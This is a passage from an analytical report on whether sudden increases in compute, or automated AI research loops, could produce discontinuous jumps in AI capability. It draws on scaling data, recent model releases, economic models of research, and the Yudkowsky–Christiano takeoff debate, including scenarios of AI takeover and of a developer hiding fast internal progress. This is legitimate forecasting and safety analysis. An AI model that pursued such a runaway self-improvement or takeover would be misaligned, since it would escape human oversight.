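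Even if Kokotajlo is right, his answer is of little use for predicting what a feasible influx would do, because a trillionfold increase in compute equals twenty years of fourfold annual growth. If his 90 percent were spread evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude, each tenfold step would have a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold for transformative AI. Someone can be certain that enough compute would transform AI and still expect only modest gains from the next tenfold step.

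### What a developer loses by skipping sizes

A developer that skips intermediate model sizes gives up the experience, revenue and user data that come with them. AI Impacts does not know how much that would weaken the larger model, but experiments on algorithms give some idea.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute scale of 2017, and that an early form of the Transformer had a 352-fold advantage at the compute scale of 2023.

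Improvements that grew with scale accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the largest figures depend on extrapolating far beyond that size, and small errors in the measured slopes would change those figures a lot.

If they are right, a large run helps most when the developer already uses the right algorithm, but a developer that has only run small experiments may not know which algorithm that is. Some methods might even reduce performance on small runs and improve it on large ones. Similarly, Khatri and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning method that leads at a small compute budget can fall behind at a larger one.

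GPT-3 shows how much compute such a mistake can waste. Kaplan's experiments, mostly on small models, had suggested that developers should put most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the best ratio under the corrected law is around 20. By that law, a model with the best balance of parameters and text would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the compute.

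That loss of efficiency is modest compared with a tenfold influx. A developer that wasted 40 percent of a tenfold larger run would still have the equivalent of a sixfold increase. Other failures, such as training becoming unstable at a size nobody had tried, could waste more compute, and scaling laws do not predict them.

### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4 is the best evidence that a large step in compute can put one developer far ahead. It scored 126 on the ECI at its release in March 2023, while Google's PaLM 2, released two months later, scored 115. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no model since has led for nearly as long. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and a typical leader held it for about seven weeks.

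A developer can be a year ahead of its competitors without being a year ahead of the trend. GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, but this only kept OpenAI on trend. Competitors had not yet trained a comparable model, or had not released one.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a more direct test. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that it took about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run are consistent with this, implying 4 to 18 times as much at 25 percent utilization. But GPT-4.5 came 23 months after GPT-4. At the trend rate of four to five times a year, compute would have grown 15- to 23-fold in that time, so OpenAI was slightly behind the trend.

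GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, close to the trend for models that do not reason before answering. This was a record for such models, 1.8 points above the one set three weeks earlier, and put GPT-4.5 about three months ahead of the trend of 6 points a year. The uncertainty range, from 134.9 to 139.4, is wide enough that it may not have been ahead at all.

GPT-4.5 scored below the best models overall. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8 with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. Improving a model through reinforcement learning had come to require less compute than a tenfold larger pre-training run.

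OpenAI drew the same conclusion with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about three times as much as GPT-4, though it calls this figure speculative. GPT-5 still scored 150, 24 points more than GPT-4. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 to 15 points, the additional compute accounts for at most 8 of the 24. The rest came from better methods, some of which OpenAI found by using compute for experiments.

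### xAI's sudden entry

xAI is the clearest example of a developer that gained a large amount of compute quickly. In 2024 it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Running for three months at 25 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4's training. Grok 3 followed in February 2025, between five and six months after the cluster opened. Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, came out in July.

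xAI's score on the ECI rose from 130.8 with Grok-2 in December 2024 to 146.9 with Grok 4 seven months later. This rate of 28 points a year was twice as fast as the best score was rising, and it brought xAI from well behind the leaders to within a point of the record. The compute clearly helped xAI catch up, as did the methods it could adopt and the trained staff it could hire from a mature industry.

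Grok 4's additional compute did not put xAI ahead of the leaders. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher, with about an eighth of the compute if both estimates are right. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 to 15 points, Grok 4 should have led by 4 to 13 points. The difference suggests that xAI's methods were six to fourteen months behind OpenAI's, or that xAI used its compute much less efficiently.

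xAI may have pushed reinforcement learning past the point where more compute helped much. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that the company spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, which it calls a first for the industry. Models trained with far less still performed well. DeepSeek's R1, in its version of May 2025, scored within five points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

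Results on some individual tests were more dramatic. TBPN Digest reports that Grok 4 scored 44.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 26.9 percent for the next-best model. That score came from a version that ran several copies at once and used outside tools, and a lead on one test is weak evidence in any case. TBPN Digest also suspects that Grok 4 got a perfect score on a mathematics competition because it had already seen questions from it in training. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which can inflate the ECI too, though combining many tests reduces the effect of any single one.

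The advantage did not last. By July 2026, Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind the record, or about seven months at the recent pace.

### Meta before and after Llama 4

Meta had more money and chips than xAI but got less from them at first. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters was one point behind the record, while Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was almost twelve points behind.

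The comparison is weaker evidence about the returns to compute than it seems, because Meta did not release a model that used its new compute. It announced a much larger model, Behemoth, alongside Maverick but did not release it. By Meta's published figures, Maverick used 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, that is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth as much as the largest Llama 3.1. Maverick was a good model for that level of compute, since it scored four points more than its far larger predecessor.

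Meta then reorganized its AI work, hired researchers at great expense and rented more compute. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It scored 152.6, a gain of almost 20 points for Meta while the record rose by 14. In an earlier edition of the index, it scored 154.6 and was closer to the leaders. Three months after the release, an updated version was about eight points behind the record. Meta has not published Muse Spark's training compute, so it is unknown how much the extra chips contributed.

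The next table compares each of the five models' scores with the best score at the time. It converts each gap into months at a rate of 14 points a year, and dates Grok 3 to April 2025, when xAI opened it to software developers.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Record at the time | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About 2 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 | 142.7 | 4 |
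| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 | 144.6 | 10 |
| Grok 3 (April 2025) | Unknown | 139.1 | 144.6 | 5 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 | 147.5 | Less than 1 |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Unknown | 152.6 | 158.6 | 5 |

None of them set an overall record. The trend also kept rising while each developer put its compute to use. More than nine months passed between the start of construction at Colossus and the release of Grok 3. At the recent pace, the best score rises by about 11 points in that time, which can be more than a tenfold increase in compute adds.

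### Steps much larger than tenfold

These cases are evidence about roughly tenfold increases in compute. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 took 25 times as much as GPT-4, but only two or three times as much as GPT-4.5. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger, but it took almost three years, and OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in between. No developer has published the result of a direct hundredfold increase.

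A thousandfold increase in compute could raise capability by more or less than three separate tenfold increases would. Better methods could offset GPT-4.5's additional compute because they were worth about as much as a tenfold increase. They would not have offset a thousandfold increase, which would add 15 to 45 points, or one to three years of progress, at 5 to 15 points per tenfold step. A larger step is also more likely to carry a model past a threshold where it can do a whole job without supervision. But the scaling law is less reliable for larger steps, and the developer has less experience to draw on and may run out of suitable text or training problems.

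A single run on nearly all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have used about 60 times Grok 4's compute. If the same range of 5 to 15 points still held at that scale, the model would have gained between seven months and two years of progress. A gain of seven months would hardly stand out among the record holders of 2026, while two years would exceed any lead since the ECI's data begins. Even two years would be far short of the ten that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

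## Compute that runs automated researchers

A training run ten times larger gives a developer one better model. If that model can do AI research, the developer can use some of its chips to run many copies that look for better training methods, and others to run experiments that test the copies' ideas. This is the strongest route from an influx of compute to a jump in capability, because each improvement could speed up the next.

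### How the loop works

The loop has four steps:

1. A developer runs AI systems as researchers.
2. They propose changes to algorithms, data or training methods and test them in experiments, which also need chips.
3. The changes that work raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same chips can train a better model or run more copies.
4. The developer puts the better or more numerous AI researchers to work, and the loop starts again.

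Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a developer that has a fixed stock of chips and one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In general, progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last.

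An influx speeds up the loop in either case. With ten times the chips, the developer would start with ten AI researchers, and the three doublings in the fading case would take about four weeks instead of nine and a half months. Each doubling would still take longer than the last, since a one-time increase in chips does not make ideas easier to find, but even a fading loop could produce a burst of progress.

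Economists measure how hard it is to find new ideas by the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They estimate 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole, then reduce this to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. The reduced range includes values below and above 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

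The example also assumes that AI systems can do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it gets more research from each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second matters because the tasks depend on one another. If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many chips are added. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

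### Labor, experiments and the elasticity of substitution

AI systems that could do all the research would still need compute for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how well research labor can replace those experiments. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With compute fixed, research output has a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, because labor can replace experiments only up to a point. If it is 1 or above, enough labor can raise output without limit.

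Economists often use this formula, here with equal weights:

research output = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, output is the square root of the product of labor and experiments. The table shows output relative to a starting value of 1.

| Elasticity | Labor ×10 | Labor ×10, experiments ×2 | Both ×10 | Unlimited labor, same experiments |
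|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 10 | No limit |

Most of the debate concerns a software-only explosion, in which algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays fixed. An influx of compute relaxes that limit. If a developer has ten times the AI labor and ten times the experiments, its research output rises tenfold, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it already has ten times the labor, doubling its experiments raises output by 83 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, where experiments are the bottleneck, and by 21 percent at an elasticity of 2.

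Automation therefore changes how much an influx of compute raises research output. While people do the research, extra chips only allow more experiments. If experiments and labor have equal weights, running ten times the experiments with the same staff multiplies output by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3, just as ten times the labor would. Once AI can do the research, extra chips can increase both experiments and labor.

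Progress may still not be ten times as fast. Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Training a new model also takes months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

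### Whether experiments limit progress

The only direct estimates of the elasticity in AI research support opposite conclusions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a small change in relative prices led the companies to use much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

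Their first specification treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the same amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips if the first specification is right, but could hardly speed up research without more chips if the second is.

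The data are not enough to determine which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute at every company. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold between a ceiling and no ceiling.

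In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find that compute matters more than labor even at an elasticity of 1. They estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, and give it two-thirds of the weight in their formula. Ten times the labor then multiplies output by only 2.2, while ten times the experiments multiplies it by 4.6. With fixed hardware, this weighting cuts their estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, to below 1, so a software-only loop would fade.

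Ho and Whitfill put little trust in those estimates. Counts of published papers leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and figures from a few companies leave out academic research. They recommend experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they discover.

The research group Forethought is less worried about the bottleneck. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an elasticity of 0.7, which economists estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would cap AI software progress at about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a developer had. Forethought considers any cap below ten times implausible. Abundant AI labor could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the process more efficient, while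 a factory has few comparable opportunities. The group's preferred range is 0.83 to 1, which implies a cap of at least 32 times the current speed.

It adds that if better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Skeptics reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and the compute those require grows along with the models. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Forethought notes that algorithmic progress did not slow down over that time. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because a growing workforce could have made up for some of the drop in experiments.

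Researchers may also be able to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. But OpenAI was using a known method, and it may be harder to find a new method that works best at large scale.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Its case depends mostly on judgment and conversations with AI researchers. Researchers disagree about how easily research labor can substitute for compute, but this matters less for an influx of compute, which allows more experiments either way.

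An influx of compute could even let a developer benefit from algorithms it has already found but can't yet fully use. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training compute limits how much algorithmic improvements can help. If AI researchers had already found algorithms that needed far more compute than was available, ten times the training compute would deliver a hundredfold gain, tenfold from the chips and tenfold from those algorithms. Nobody has shown that such a backlog exists. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their compute kept growing, and might find more efficient small-scale methods if it stopped growing.

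### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. By self-sustaining they mean that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research
- the proportional gain in research effort from a small increase in capability
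- the gain in capability from better algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the rise in a model's ECI score each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and the proportional increase in research effort from each ECI point. The paper sets the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and estimates the rise in ECI score at 6.5 points. Each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15 percent to sustain the loop.

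Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra ECI point raises productivity by roughly 9 percent. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear gain from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude models gained 16 ECI points in between, and 9 percent growth per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. However, the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and an extra point now probably helps research more than it did in early 2025.

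A loop below the threshold still amplifies an influx of compute. At 9 percent per point, the product is about 0.56. On a logarithmic scale, each gain then leads to another 0.56 times as large, and the total approaches 2.3 times the initial gain. The later gains would take years to arrive, and fewer would follow if the fourfold figure is too high.

In a second loop, better models earn more revenue, which companies spend on more chips. This loop already operates at companies such as Anthropic, but it is slower because new capacity usually takes more than a year to arrive.

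Developers are already moving compute into automated research. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI could do this by reassigning chips, without an influx of compute. If developers can expand AI labor this easily, an influx may be most useful for running experiments.

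Spending more on automated researchers can also bring little benefit. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs that much every minute or two. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The test covered only one task, and better models may get further, but the result suggests that many more copies of the same model would soon stop finding good ideas.

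AI may speed up only some parts of research. If a process has two steps that cost the same and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%, the total cost falls by only 45%. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end when an unimproved step becomes the bottleneck. They also think progress may come first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding, and spread slowly to the rest of the economy.

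### What Anthropic measures

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular figures on how much of its research AI performs, starting with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of cases, Claude either led the work or did large parts of it under close direction, but Anthropic found no area in which it worked fully on its own. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any given time.

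The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If that 26 percent took people no time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people must check what it produces. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calculated the share from internal records, including Slack messages. Such records may not show how much each task contributed to a better model.

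Other evidence suggests that Claude has become better at research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude and human researchers decide what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Better judgment would reduce the need for experiments, because researchers would waste fewer of them.

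In September, Anthropic nevertheless reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In November, METR estimated a rough doubling. The difference may be because METR's estimate was more recent and drew partly on unreleased models. Neither assessment separates the effect of automated research from that of Anthropic's rapidly growing supply of chips.

### Discontinuity or fast growth

Gains from automated research would probably arrive as fast growth instead of one large jump. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both normally triple each year, and an influx of compute raises research effort to ten times its planned level and keeps it at that multiple. Algorithms at first improve ten times as fast as usual, then more slowly as ideas get harder to find. Efficiency reaches 1.8 times its old trend after one month, 4.8 times after six months and 7 times after a year, and eventually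 levels off at ten times the trend.

A sevenfold gain equals about nine months of ordinary progress if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the developer also trained with ten times its usual compute, it would be about 20 months ahead in total. If people still did all the research and the elasticity were 0.5, ten times the experiments would put algorithms only two months ahead after a year. These figures leave out the feedback from better automated researchers, but they are also based on a larger influx than OpenAI could have had by taking over every AI chip operating in the world at the end of 2025.

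With feedback, the gains could be much larger. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress after AI can do all AI research, with compute held constant. It concludes that AI progress over one year could easily exceed three times its recent pace and might exceed ten times, but that a thirtyfold speedup would require a major change in how AI works. Forecasters in a 2025 METR study were more cautious about the near future. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave 8 percent.

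A developer progressing at ten times the old pace would be nine years ahead of the old trend after one year. AI Impacts required a ten-year lead from a single advance, but this gain would be spread across many models. If the developer finished a new model every month, each would add ten months of progress at the old pace and extend the lead by nine months. Eth and Davidson likewise say that their argument needs only ordinary improvements that feed back into research.

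The public might still see a discontinuity if a developer kept its best models for internal research. A company that made ten years of progress in a year and released only the final model would appear to have jumped nine years ahead at once, although its own researchers would have seen the progress happen gradually.

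## Whether concentration makes jumps more or less likely

The fourth premise of the argument for a jump is that developers won't already have made the gain in smaller steps. This premise is more plausible when few developers can take those steps. Five companies now lead the field, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are probably increasing their share of the world's compute. Fewer developers could mean larger steps, but those that remain still compete hard for any gain they can get from compute.

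### Why cheap gains should already be taken

Some people expect extra hardware to make AI suddenly much better, based on a comparison with brains. Humans have larger brains than other apes, and only humans do physics. If size explains most of that difference, a somewhat larger AI system might gain a great deal too. AI Impacts doubts the comparison, since evolution was not selecting for physics. It also argues that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers have every reason to use a lot of it early. By the time AI gets close to human level, they will already be using huge amounts and little of the easy gain will be left, so a jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly.

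Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same argument in terms of investment in a 2018 essay on AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits during those six months. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate the essay passage by passage.

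At today's returns to compute, the half-price model would be only slightly worse. If ten times the compute adds 5 to 15 points on the ECI, halving the compute lowers the score by 1.5 to 4.5 points, or one to four months of recent progress. Customers also pay a lot for models well short of human level. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The company had noticed the gain but could not get as much compute as it wanted.

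The argument assumes that buyers know what compute is worth and can pay for it and use it. A company that underestimates the returns delays the gains, and could make several years' worth at once if it changed its mind. A company that judges the returns correctly may still be unable to borrow enough, or may buy less than it wants because a mistake would bankrupt it. A law can also stop all companies from making gains they know are available.

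Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, accepts that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an extremely intelligent one. But he argues that its results may not be the ones that persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. He also grants that an earlier system, such as a superhuman translator, might earn good money for six months, but he doesn't think this would prevent the later jump.

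### Spare money in 2020

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, thought such a change of mind was about to happen. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* he compared the cost of GPT-3 with the budgets of the largest technology companies. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital, and he rounded their combined spending to $100 billion. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion, or 1 percent of that total. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

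Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times as large at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. He considered what might prevent this, including the supply of text and the difficulty of linking hundreds of thousands of chips. The supply of chips was one of the more serious obstacles. GPT-3's hardware was worth about 1 percent of what Nvidia sold to data centers in a quarter, so a single project 100 times as large would have needed about a whole quarter's sales.

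The next table shows what happened to the largest training runs. Its last column assumes that compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-3's release in May 2020.

| Model | Release | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Steady fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67× | 50× |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 170× | 130× |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 670× | 720× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1,700× | 1,200× |

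Google's first model with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute came out almost three and a half years after Jones's post. None of the four models was more than about three months ahead of steady growth. Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate draws partly on these models, so the match is little evidence of how predictable the growth was, but it does rule out a leap. Spending took even longer to reach 100 times GPT-3's level. Grok 4 came out five years after Jones's post and cost around $500 million to train, which is what 100 GPT-3s would have cost by his figures.

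Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill." He still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder to convince than he expected.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022), a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalls that most researchers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing because a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 had brought only moderate gains in test scores. Gwern had explained in a comment under Jones's post that Google's own AI researchers wanted results they could soon put into products, while DeepMind expected to rebuild the brain's abilities one module at a time over another decade or two. OpenAI had less money than DeepMind and could not win by the same method, so it bet on scale. Two years later, Gwern found that both Google and DeepMind had moved a long way toward OpenAI's view.

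The episode is evidence against the strict form of AI Impacts' argument, because rich, well-informed companies passed up a large gain for years although it would have cost them about 1 percent of their budgets. It is also evidence against a jump, because companies changed their minds one at a time and each then scaled up in stages.

ChatGPT led many buyers to increase their AI spending at the same time. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after its release, then grew by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest training runs still stayed close to its trend of fourfold growth a year, perhaps because new chips take time to install and the extra ones went to many different buyers.

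A repeat of 2020 would be much harder to pay for. A training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would cost about $50 billion, as much as OpenAI planned to spend on all compute in 2026. A company that suddenly decided such a run was worthwhile could no longer fund it from 1 percent of its budget.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

Christiano's essay revived a 2008 dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson, who expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. The dispute is partly about how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones.

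*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes the positions of Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano. Hanson expects no discontinuity and no explosion of self-improvement. He expects many comparable AI systems to coexist in an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Yudkowsky expects both a discontinuity and an explosion, with one project or a few far ahead of the rest. Christiano also expects an explosion, but he agrees with Hanson that there would be no discontinuity and that many comparable systems would exist.

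If progress consists of many small advances, as Hanson thinks, no company can have many that its competitors lack. A company with more compute finds some advances sooner, and its competitors copy or rediscover them. Concentration of compute would then have little effect on the size of steps in capability.

Yudkowsky answers that some technologies do almost nothing until the last part is in place. A year before Bitcoin, no currency had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in computer Go. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction has nearly died out after 10,000 generations, but if they produce 1,001, it has grown about 22,000-fold.

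The nuclear comparison is relevant to the loop in which AI improves AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each gain currently leads to another about 0.56 times as large, which multiplies the original gain by 2.3 in total. At 0.9 the multiplier would be 10, and at 0.99 it would be 100. A developer that approached the threshold of 1 slowly would therefore see its gains grow much larger well before the loop sustained itself. It would get no such warning if a single discovery raised the figure from 0.56 to above 1.

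AlphaGo is weaker evidence for jumps than it looks, because few well-funded teams had tried to build a strong Go program before DeepMind did, and AI Impacts' argument covers only gains that people were already competing for. AI Impacts has the same doubt about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system that played several games, because it does not know whether anyone had put much effort into building such a system before. By contrast, several rich companies now build general-purpose language models and sell them to the same customers.

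Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how the world economy will grow. Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until AI abruptly takes over. The evidence from 2026 does not show which of them is right. Anthropic's revenue grew extraordinarily fast, but at $30 billion, it is only about 0.03 percent of world output.

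Their dispute also affects how to interpret concentration. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that a discontinuity makes it likely that one project leads, because some project has to reach it first. High fixed costs also keep competitors out, while easily traded improvements help them catch up. A single dominant developer could therefore be the result of a jump instead of its cause.

### How releases divide progress into steps

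If training compute grows fourfold a year and a single developer releases one model a year, each model uses four times as much compute as the last. If four equally good developers take turns, with one release every three months, each model uses about 1.4 times as much as the one before it (4^(1/4) ≈ 1.41). With the ECI rising 14 points a year, the gain per release shrinks from 14 points to 3.5.

The single developer could produce the same small steps by releasing a model every quarter. If all four developers released their models in the same week each year, the public would see one large step each year. The number of developers matters mainly because a company with competitors has a reason to release each improvement quickly.

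In practice the steps have been even smaller, since the typical record holder in The Decoder's count kept the lead for only about seven weeks. In that time, fourfold yearly growth multiplies compute by 1.2, and the best score rises by about 2 points. But the count treats each model separately, even when the same company made both the old and new record holders. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 appear consecutively on Epoch AI's list of record holders, so a company can stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks.

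Scores published by Epoch AI give a rough idea of how much competing releases reduce the size of jumps in the best score. The table shows the largest single rise in that score from June 2025 to June 2026, first counting all developers' models and then as if only one company had released any.

| Developers included | Largest step | Points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.4 | 3 |
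| OpenAI only | GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.2 | 4 |
| Anthropic only | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Google only | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 7.3 | 6 |

The largest step would have been about a quarter larger if OpenAI had been the only developer, and about twice as large if Google had been, though that is still only half a year's progress. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The comparison also assumes that each company would have kept the same release schedule without competitors, when it would probably have released less often.

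GPT-4 led for a year while other developers were still catching up with OpenAI's bet on scale, so its lead is a better guide to what happens when one developer is far ahead. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

Followers also limit a leader's advantage. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. The two figures don't quite match, because at 14 points a year an 8-point gap takes nearly seven months to close. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, supports the longer estimate, since it scored 152.7, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models overall have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

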